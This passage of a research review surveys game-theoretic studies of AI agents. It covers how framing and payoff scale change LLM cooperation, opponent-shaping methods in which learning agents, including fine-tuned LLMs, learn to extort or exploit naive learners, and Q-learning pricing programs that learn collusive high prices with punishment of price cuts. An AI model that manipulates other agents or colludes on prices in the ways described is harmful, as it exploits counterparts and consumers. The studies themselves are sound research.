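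They also tested whether adding text about institutions could improve the outcome for six of the models. A recommendation from a trusted mediator worked best, raising the rate of welfare-maximising outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, messages and contracts made the worst outcome, in which both players stand firm, more common. It occurred in 6% of games without them, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models that read that the other player would give way often stood firm. This is the best response to a player who gives way, so in this case the models followed the payoffs.

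### Allies, enemies and business meetings

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, examined which parts of a story affect models' choices. They used Llama 3.3 70B to write one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma stories that varied in topic, in the relationship between the players and in whether the setting was real or imaginary. The stories described the consequences of each choice without giving numbers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then each chose twice in every story, with the labels A and B swapped the second time.

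GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44% of the time. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about 21st-century world politics but only 26% of those about sport. The effect of a setting could depend on other features of the story. When GPT-4o dealt with allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in real settings and 37% in imaginary ones. Swapping the labels changed the decision in 15% of cases for both Llama and Claude, and in 21% for GPT-4o.

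Much of the variation was systematic. A simple statistical model correctly predicted between 70% and 74% of the choices using only the topic, relationship, setting and label order.

The benchmark that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues published in July 2026 contains no new trials, so it adds no further evidence. They read cooperation rates off charts in an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari, which stated the payoffs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. They compared only two of its settings, a business meeting and a conversation between friends. By their readings, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 Prisoner's Dilemmas set in a business meeting and in about 296 of 300 set between friends.

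Averaged over three models and four games, the friendly setting raised cooperation by about 44 points. To be cautious, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues multiplied this by an arbitrary factor of 0.7 and reported 30.7 points, with a 95% interval of 29.7 to 31.6. The interval reflects chance variation in the reconstructed counts but doesn't cover errors in reading the charts. The benchmark offers a useful definition of robustness, but its numbers are evidence only about Lorè and Heydari's three old models.

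### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

A new story might plausibly give players a reason to act differently. Multiplying every payoff by a positive constant λ is a cleaner test. If defecting earns D more than cooperating on average, given what a player expects from the other, it now earns λD more. This has the same sign, so the best choice stays the same. The patience needed for cooperation in a repeated game doesn't change either, because λ cancels:

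(5λ − 3λ)/(5λ − λ) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

According to expected-utility theory, multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number, adding a constant to them, or doing both does not change the game. Rescaling had no significant effect on cooperation in the pooled human experiments described earlier.

Payoff scale can affect how a learner plays, however. In multiplicative weights, payoffs enter only as ηu, the step size times the payoff, so multiplying payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten. But a language model's parameters stay fixed during a game. It adapts only to the history in its prompt, through in-context learning, and the theory doesn't cover how payoff size should affect that.

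*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three payoff scales in English and Vietnamese with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, reports a much larger experiment. Five newer models each played against a copy of themselves in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma about a criminal interrogation. The penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. The researchers ran the games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

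Both players knew which round was the last, so backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round at every scale. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales, and how many percentage points higher its rate was when the prompt described it as cooperative instead of selfish.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, λ ≤ 0.1 | Persona effect, λ ≥ 0.25 |
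|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Scale affected every model's choices by more than chance would explain, but in different ways. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes. GPT also became more cooperative as the numbers grew, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative. An average of the five models describes none of them well, and it reduces the range to 15 points.

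Han and colleagues don't know why models sometimes cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. All five did so when no penalty exceeded 1, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale.

Language also changed the effect of scale. For a given model, the effect was typically about twice as large in the most sensitive language as in the least sensitive. This comparison between languages is flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. The effect of scale within each language doesn't depend on this comparison, since the wording stayed the same as the numbers changed.

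The cooperation also doesn't look much like the reciprocity in the folk theorem. All five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, though the difference was small for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected.

### A model with shifting payoff weights

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried to explain such behaviour by adding other motives to the stated payoffs. One of their games is the two-firm market from the previous section, with demand fixed at 15. If the firms sell x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns

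π₁ = x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂).

In equilibrium each firm sells 5 and earns 25. If each sold 3.75, both would earn about 28.1. Yao and colleagues suppose that firm 1's agent maximises

V₁ = π₁ + θ₁π₂ − (γ₁/2)(x₁ − x₂)².

Here θ₁ is the weight on the other firm's payoff and γ₁ is the weight on keeping the two quantities similar. The agent's best choice then satisfies

15 − 2x₁ − x₂ − θ₁x₂ − γ₁(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

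The weights change from round to round:

θ(t+1) = max(ε, I) × (τ/T) × exp(−κE)

γ(t+1) = max(0, ργ(t) + E − αA).

I is 1 if the agent can see individual opponents' actions and 0 if it sees only totals, and ε is a small constant. T is the number of rounds and τ is how many remain. E is the amount by which the opponent sells more than cooperation requires, and A is the amount by which it sells less. The constants κ, ρ and α set the strength of each response. Concern for the other firm fades near the end of the game and after a betrayal. The second weight, the pressure to match the opponent, grows after a betrayal, eases after a concession, and drops to zero in the last round or if matching would cost too much.

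Yao and colleagues derived these rules by comparing the written reasoning of the agents, which ran on Gemini Pro, with their choices. To estimate the weights, the researchers put the observed quantities into the best-choice equation. For example, when one agent cut its quantity to 4 while the other stayed at 5, they set γ to zero and found θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. By round 5 both agents sold 3.75, which gives θ = 1.

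This method can't identify both weights, because each choice gives one equation with two unknowns. After the experimenters made the opponent raise its quantity to 5.625, the agent sold 5. Yao and colleagues interpreted this as θ = 0 and γ = 1, meaning that trust had collapsed and punishment had begun. But any pair with γ = 1 + 9θ fits that choice equally well, including θ = 0.1 and γ = 1.9.

The update rule also conflicts with the fitted values of θ. In a ten-round game, the factor τ/T limits θ to at most 0.6 in round 5 and 0.2 in round 9, but the fitted values are 1.0 and 0.6. The equations describe only the general pattern of retaliation and late defection.

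The written reasoning is also weak evidence of motive. Yao and colleagues used a similar bidding game, and in their published prompt for cooperative play they tell agents to establish low bids, match cooperation and punish exploitation. An agent that writes about punishment may therefore be repeating its instructions. When the prompt asked only for the highest immediate payoff, play converged to the Nash equilibrium. Even without such hints, the reason a model writes alongside its choice may not have caused that choice. Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning before the model chooses and checking whether the choice changes accordingly.

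One result doesn't depend on the fitted weights. In games with more than two agents, cooperation broke down and play became erratic when the agents saw only the total quantity. The total is all a firm needs to calculate its payoff, so an agent that cared only about its own earnings in that round would have no use for the individual quantities. In a repeated game, though, an agent can use them to decide whom to reward or punish.

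### Mistakes, unstated payoffs or learned norms

Some of these differences are surely mistakes. A model that changes its decision when A and B swap places is responding to something irrelevant. In Lorè and Heydari's business setting, GPT-3.5 cooperated only 19% of the time in a game where cooperation was always the better choice. But mistakes don't easily explain the behaviour of stronger models. GPT-5.2 named the game correctly in 96% of GT-HarmBench scenarios, and Claude 4.5 Opus consistently found the dominant action when given only the matrix. Robinson and Burden found just as much variation among answers that explicitly identified a Prisoner's Dilemma.

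Another possibility is that the stories imply payoffs missing from the matrix. Suppose defecting against an ally later reduces a player's payoff by k. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, defection then earns 5 − k against a cooperator, compared with 3 from cooperating, and 1 − k against a defector, compared with 0. If k is above 2, cooperation is always better. If k is between 1 and 2, the game becomes Chicken. A model that cooperates may therefore be playing sensibly in a different game. One of Robinson and Burden's stories, about the IMF and the World Bank, describes the gain from defecting as "short-term", which suggests a later penalty.

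Some set of unstated payoffs can justify almost any choice, so this explanation needs independent evidence of which payoffs the model is acting on.

Models may also have learned norms, such as "cooperate with friends", that they apply largely regardless of the payoffs. Lorè and Heydari's results for GPT-4 fit this idea. In the business setting, its cooperation rate went from 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 100% in the game where cooperation always gives the higher payoff. Between friends, the rate was at least 98% in all four games. But GPT-4 would show the same pattern if it placed a very large value on friendship that was not included in the stated payoffs.

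The scaling experiment counts against simple versions of both ideas. In a single round of that game, defecting reduces the penalty by 2λ or 4λ, so a fixed unstated disadvantage to defecting, or a fixed preference for cooperation, should matter most when λ is small. Cooperation should then fall as λ rises, but for GPT and Grok it rose. Han and colleagues suggest that models may represent small decimals differently, or that companies' training methods may affect how models weigh numbers against instructions. Formatting alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because adding a third decimal place changed Gemini's cooperation by only about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a tenfold increase in the payoffs.

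All of this evidence comes from models that companies have since superseded, and none of it covers the flagship models released in the second half of 2026. Han and colleagues tested the most recent of these models, but most were lighter versions of their makers' main models. Some of the old tests can't be repeated, because the providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could test them again.

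Researchers could test for unstated payoffs by asking a model to value every outcome in a story, including effects on reputation and future dealings, and then checking whether its choices in fresh conversations match those values. They could also tell the model that the stated payoffs already include these effects. If the model still cooperated against its own valuations, a norm or a mistake would be a more likely explanation.

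To test whether a model is following a norm, Han and colleagues propose keeping the story and changing the payoffs until cooperation hurts both players. A model following a simple norm would still cooperate. They also propose comparing an open model before and after it is trained to follow instructions, to see whether that training produces the effect. To test for mistakes, they suggest writing the numbers in words or scientific notation, and ranking the outcomes without numbers.

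## Agents that shape what other agents learn

Anyone who influences a learner's payoffs can steer what it learns, and in a repeated game every player has this influence over the others. Researchers call the deliberate use of this influence opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner. Opponent shaping violates an assumption of the usual equilibrium calculation, which is that each player takes the others' strategies as given.

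### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can claim an unfair share of the gains from cooperation by following a simple fixed rule. In their example, which uses the standard payoffs, this player, called the extortioner, cooperates with a probability that depends only on the last round.

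| Last round | Extortioner cooperates with probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1. Under this rule, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Press and Dyson call this ratio the extortion factor.

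To see why it holds, let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, in the order of the table. The extortioner cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of rounds. Its responses to the previous round must produce the same share, so

(11/13)v₁ + (1/2)v₂ + (7/26)v₃ = v₁ + v₂,

which simplifies to −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃ = 0. The extortioner's average gain above 1 is 2v₁ − v₂ + 4v₃, and the opponent's is 2v₁ + 4v₂ − v₃. Subtracting three times the opponent's gain from the extortioner's leaves −4v₁ − 13v₂ + 7v₃, which is zero.

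If the opponent always defects, both players get 1. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the opponent earns 21/11 (about 1.91) and the extortioner earns 41/11 (about 3.73). Always cooperating is the opponent's best response, although it earns the opponent less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

A learner can find this response without understanding the game. Suppose it starts by always defecting, then tries cooperating once after a round of mutual defection. It loses 1 in that round, but the extortioner then cooperates an average of 7/13 times before play returns to mutual defection, and the learner earns 4 more than usual each time. The net gain is 28/13 − 1 = 15/13, so the learner will cooperate more often. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that repeatedly made small changes to increase their scores against an extortion factor of 5. All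 of them ended up giving the extortioner its maximum of 3.94 while earning 1.59 themselves. Press and Dyson had no proof that this always happens, but they did prove that remembering more rounds doesn't help the opponent.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner could earn 5 a round by always defecting, so the result is not a Nash equilibrium. But a learner would respond to constant defection by no longer cooperating, so the extortioner does better in the long run by holding its strategy fixed while the other player adapts.

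An opponent who realises that the extortioner might change its strategy can instead refuse to give in, for example by playing tit-for-tat, which always gives both players equal average scores in the long run. The only equal scores compatible with an extortion factor of 3 are 1 each, so the extortioner gains nothing until it offers fairer terms. *Outlearning extortioners* develops a similar idea with "unbending" strategies, which can lead an adapting extortioner towards fairness, as in the donation game described earlier. But refusing lowers the opponent's own score, and it achieves nothing if the extortioner never adapts.

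Extortion can also work against people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human subjects with computer players. When the game was long enough and the subjects knew they faced a computer, extortion earned more than a generous strategy, and more than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

But extortioners do badly against one another. If each must gain three times as much as the other, neither can gain anything, and both earn 1. An extortioner could avoid this by recognising other extortioners and treating them differently, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that this advantage would not last, because opposing strategies would evolve to counter the recognition.

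### LOLA and the opponent's next step

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies with algebra. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that lets a learning agent find its own strategies. Agents that use LOLA were an early example of learning-aware agents, which take into account how their actions change what others learn.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its payoff after the opponent's next learning step:

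V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

When this step is small, the new objective is close to V₁ + Δθ₂ ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The agent differentiates it with respect to θ₁, including the effect of θ₁ on Δθ₂, and follows the direction

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The last factor measures how the agent's strategy changes the direction in which its opponent learns. Multiplying it by ∂V₁/∂θ₂ gives that change's value to the agent. Foerster and colleagues omit a further term that comes from the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂.

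For example, suppose Column cooperates with probability q in every round of the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Row cooperates with probability r if Column cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Without discounting, their average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq²

V₂ = 1 − q + 4rq − rq².

At r = q = 0.5, raising r changes Row's own payoff at a rate of −0.75, so a naive Row will reciprocate less. But Row gains 3 for each unit increase in q, and each unit increase in r adds 3 to Column's incentive to raise q. The shaping term is therefore 9η, where η is Column's step size. If η is 0.1, the total is −0.75 + 0.9 = 0.15, so a Row that accounts for Column's learning will reciprocate more.

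Row can do this only because it reacts to what Column did. In a single round, Column gains more by defecting if Row cooperates more often, so the shaping term would push Row towards defection.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator. The agents remembered one round and used exact derivatives. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. In repeated Matching Pennies, where ordinary gradient learners spiral outwards, LOLA agents almost always settled at equal probabilities. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting its opponent now will make the agent itself easier to exploit after the opponent's next learning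 step.

LOLA also led to cooperation in the Coin Game, where two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners collected coins indiscriminately, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour. These LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, which competing companies would rarely allow. When they had to estimate the parameters from observed behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

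### When both agents try to shape each other

A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive, so when two LOLA agents play each other, both assumptions are wrong. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, describe this behaviour as arrogant, because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. This can lead them to move away from a stable fixed point, to which ordinary gradient learners would return after a small disturbance.

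One remedy is to assume that the opponent also uses LOLA, then that it expects this, and so on, but Willi and colleagues showed that this sequence may never converge. In one simple game, they measured the mismatch between each agent's assumption about the other and what the other would actually do. With an assumed step size of 0.1, the mismatch almost vanished by the sixth level of reasoning, but with a step size of 1 it grew from 128 for ordinary LOLA to more than 131,000.

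COLA avoids the sequence by searching directly for two learning steps, f₁ and f₂, that are each correct given the other:

f₁ = α ∂V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁

f₂ = α ∂V₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂.

It trains neural networks to satisfy both equations. In experiments, it worked over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA and usually led to good joint outcomes. But Willi and colleagues proved that even agents with correct assumptions about each other can move away from stable fixed points, so the mistaken assumption can't fully explain LOLA's instability.

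Another weakness of LOLA is that it looks only one learning step ahead. Christopher Lu and others addressed this in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), which treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. The opponent updates its strategy after each episode, while the shaper tries to maximise its total payoff over all the episodes:

J = J₁ + J₂ + … + J_E.

The shaper observes how its opponent's behaviour changes and learns by trial and error how to influence it, without needing the opponent's parameters or learning rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper played tit-for-tat against a naive learner until the learner was cooperative enough, then exploited it. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the method so that a single network could both play the game and shape the opponent.

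### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Learning-aware agents extort naive ones, so it was puzzling that two LOLA agents cooperate with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) explains this in three steps.

A learning-aware agent develops a strategy like Press and Dyson's when it faces a naive learner, even if it starts by always defecting. It does this because it accounts for how rewarding cooperation makes the naive learner cooperate more.

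When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating. In the earlier example, two players with an extortion factor of 3 fall into mutual defection, which earns each of them 1 a round. If one then cooperates once, it gains an average total of 3.25 above that baseline before mutual defection returns, and its partner gains 9.75. Each therefore has an incentive to cooperate more often after mutual defection. As both adjust, their strategies become less extortionate and more cooperative.

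Learning-aware agents learn extortion by playing against naive learners. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only against one another, mutual defection persisted, because the agents had no chance to see how their actions affected a learner. In a mixed group, playing against naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, and playing against one another moved them from extortion towards cooperation. The two effects together led to robust cooperation between the learning-aware agents. In the mixed group, constant mutual defection was no longer a Nash equilibrium.

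The same account explains LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its real opponent's current strategy. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated opponent is still much like the real one, so both pressures are present. After 20 steps, the simulated opponent has changed so much that only the incentive to extort remains. In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, pairs of such agents earned little because each tried to extort the other. Adding the naive gradient to their updates improved the outcome, as the account predicts.

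Meulemans and colleagues also developed a method for agents that learn from noisy experience. A naive learner usually updates its strategy after a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100 games, an action affects the current payoff in only one game, but it also influences the update, which affects play in the next 100. The method therefore gives each action credit for later payoffs across the whole batch. When the researchers trained the same network with Lu's learning rule, which gives the current game too much weight, the agents ended up defecting.

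### Learning about an opponent within one game

In these experiments, researchers created separate groups of naive and learning-aware agents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether one agent could play both roles. It would adapt to its opponent during a game through in-context learning. Between games, training would adjust its weights so that it could gradually learn to exploit the way others adapt.

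The agents were small recurrent neural networks that played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Agents earned 1 point each for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy chosen at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learning agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

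The random opponents gave the agents a reason to adapt during a game. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so in a long game it benefits the agent only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than one half. If the random strategies reacted only to the agent's last move, just one in eight would respond that strongly. An agent therefore has to work out whether its opponent reciprocates, and exploit any opponent that doesn't.

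Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard form of actor–critic learning that treats other agents as part of the environment. The second, called Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. The agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each action. It then chooses action a with a probability proportional to

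p(a) exp(βQ(a)),

where p(a) is the network's prediction of its own action. The researchers train a new network on all the games so far and repeat the process 30 times. They also relate the points where this process settles to equilibria among agents that predict one another.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another, on average over ten random starting points. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up to find out why. In one version, they told each agent at the start of a game whether it faced another learning agent and, if not, gave it the fixed opponent's exact probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so that the agents met only each other. In both versions, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other.

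Identifying an agent's opponents removes its need to adapt during the game. An agent that knows it is facing another learner can defect from the start, which leaves its opponent with no adaptation to exploit and no incentive to reward cooperation. The other comparison is harder to interpret for the predictive method, because Weis and colleagues also changed its initial training data from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies to random sequences of actions.

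They also tested each step of the explanation separately. An agent trained only on random fixed strategies learned to find a good response within a game. When they froze its weights and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 a round with the predictive method and 1.25 with A2C. The predictive extortioner took more than its share but earned slightly less than the 1 it would have earned under full cooperation. When two extortioners trained against each other, both became more cooperative, first within games and then across them, though some A2C pairs later fell back into defection.

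These experiments support the explanation better than a single successful training run would. But if agents know which round is last, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round of a 100-round game. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as an approximation of an endless game because their networks are too small to play the two differently. More capable agents might learn to exploit the fixed ending, which could undo the cooperation.

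### Shaping between language models

Language models can also learn to shape one another. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Each model read a description of the game and the last round's actions, then replied with a single token, such as C or D. The naive copy updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The shaper updated its weights only after five episodes, to maximise its total payoff, and its prompt included a count of all the outcomes so far.

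After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows average payoffs per round for two naive learners and for a shaper paired with a naive learner.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

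In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector gets 4, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent could have guaranteed at least 1 by always defecting, but it learned to cooperate almost all the time with a shaper that almost always defected. Press and Dyson's extortioner has to leave its victim some reason to cooperate, so it could get at most about 3.67 here. The shaper got more than that because its opponent failed to learn a better response. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its cooperation, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

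The shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within the episode, both still earned a payoff of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shaping also worked when the opponent initially cooperated with a probability of about 75%, 50% or 25%.

But the opponents were unusually easy to exploit. They remembered only the last round, changed their weights slowly and were penalized in training for moving far from the original model. In Matching Pennies, Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the naive learners' learning rate to a tenth of its usual value because the learners otherwise settled on predictable strategies. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for each game. The results show that a learner can end up far below the payoff it could guarantee itself, but not that a model with more memory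 or a better learning rule would.

Shaping helped both players in Stag Hunt, where 90% of naive pairs had settled on the worse equilibrium. It also produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma after the researchers doubled the shaper's payoff from mutual cooperation to 6. The shaper then earned 5.88 and its opponent 2.86. The opponent's possible payoffs were the same in both versions of the dilemma, so the shaper's payoffs determined whether the opponent was exploited or led into cooperation.

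### More players and richer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from games with two players, where each has a large effect on what the other learns. In a larger group, that effect can quickly disappear. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and creates a benefit of 2, shared equally among the other N − 1 players. A shaper sees what share of the others cooperated in the last round and cooperates with that probability. If one learner cooperates, this raises the shaper's probability of cooperating by 1/(N − 1), and the learner's share of the benefit is 2/(N − 1). Its expected reward is therefore

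2/(N − 1)².

With two players, this is 2, which is more than the cost, but it falls to 0.5 with three players and 0.02 with 11. A shaper in a group needs either a way to reward or punish individuals, or enough other players who do the same.

Juan Duque and others developed Advantage Alignment, a method designed for larger groups. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) explains that the method adds a term for every other agent to the advantage an ordinary learner would use. Each term multiplies the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages by the other agent's current advantage. The agent therefore learns to favour actions that benefit the others when events have gone better than expected for it, and actions that harm them when events have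 gone worse. The method can also handle continuous actions and incomplete information. But because the sum of past advantages doesn't record who was responsible for them, the agent may reward or punish the wrong agents.

Meulemans and colleagues also used a richer two-player game, CleanUp-lite. The players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster when a nearby river is clean. Each player can spend time cleaning the river, leave the work to the other, or "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. Learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Against naive learners, they left most of the cleaning to the naive players. Even so, the naive players earned more than they did against agents trained with the earlier methods, because there were more apples and less zapping.

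The game shows that shaping can work when cooperation takes a long series of actions, but it has only two players, who can't talk, make promises or choose their partners.

### Can a new exploiter undo the cooperation?

Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version that anticipated a LOLA opponent. It earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent earned against another LOLA agent, so LOLA agents seemed to have no reason to switch to it. But the test covered only one kind of exploiter, and they warned that an adversary with a more powerful search method might succeed. Five years later, Lu's shaper succeeded, earning −0.73 against a LOLA agent that earned −2.09, which is worse than mutual defection.

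Weis and colleagues' agents may face a similar problem, because their cooperation depends on adapting in ways that others can exploit. The frozen agent that the researchers extorted had trained only against fixed strategies. A stronger test would freeze one of the cooperative agents from the mixed group, train a new agent to exploit it, and then let the original resume learning. If the original learned to resist and cooperation returned, that would be much stronger evidence that the agents' cooperation can survive exploitation.

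The mixed group may not last either. Foerster and colleagues found that a naive learner facing a LOLA agent could raise its payoff from −1.54 to −1.04 by switching to LOLA. A company whose naive agent keeps losing to extortioners has a similar reason to replace it. But in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, cooperation disappeared when there were no naive learners left. If companies replaced them all, new agents might no longer learn to cooperate. Developers could avoid this by training agents against a varied set of opponents, as Weis and colleagues did, even if some of those opponents no longer exist in the market.

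## Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

Companies have used software to set prices for years, so pricing offers evidence from real markets as well as from simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of about a third of the top 1,600 products on Amazon. Each seller's best price depends on what its rivals charge, and the rivals' software may be learning too. Regulators worry that such programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to, which economists call algorithmic collusion.

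### The profit index

Most of the experiments use Bertrand competition, in which sellers choose prices at the same time and customers then decide where to buy. The best-known version comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues published in 2020. With two sellers, each unit costs 1 to make, and seller 1's share of potential customers is

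e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. The final 1 represents customers who buy from neither. Because the products differ slightly, a small price cut attracts some of the rival's customers but not all of them.

The one-shot equilibrium price is the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. The table shows profits per 100 potential customers when both sellers charge the equilibrium price, when both charge the monopoly price, and when one undercuts the monopoly price by the most profitable amount.

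| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (equilibrium) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

The profit index measures how far sellers have moved from the first row towards the second:

Δ = (π − π_N)/(π_M − π_N),

where π is their average profit, π_N the equilibrium profit and π_M the monopoly profit. It is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at monopoly, so an average profit of 28 gives an index of about 0.5. The index usually looks higher than the prices do. If both sellers charge 1.70, halfway between the two benchmark prices, it is already 0.71, because profit barely changes near its maximum.

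The monopoly price can also be an equilibrium if the sellers meet repeatedly. A seller that undercuts once gains 41.2 − 33.7 = 7.5, but loses 11.5 a round if the price then returns permanently to 1.47. The threat of this loss deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least 7.5/(41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. Sellers with a profit index above zero may therefore have found one of the many equilibria that the folk theorem allows, rather than be making mistakes.

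### What the Q-learning sellers learned

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a program that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method described earlier. The program treats the pair of prices from the previous round as its state and keeps a table estimating each price's long-run value in every state. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often as training goes on.

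The programs learned to charge more than the equilibrium price, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to collude. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price after training. The other cut its price too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This punishment, which no one had programmed, resembles a milder version of the permanent threat described above.

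Many economists regard punishing price cuts as the defining feature of collusion. Joseph Harrington's 2018 definition, which Calvano and colleagues adopted, applies the word only to firms that reward one another for high prices and punish departures from them. On this view, sellers that keep prices high without punishment are failing to optimize, since each could easily profit by undercutting the others.

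The experiment's practical relevance was less clear. Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and a rival who knows how it works can exploit it. In a 2025 overview, Bichler and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum and others, who found that collusion broke down when they moved trained programs to a different market. Bichler and colleagues also found little evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning.

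### Punishment or incomplete exploration

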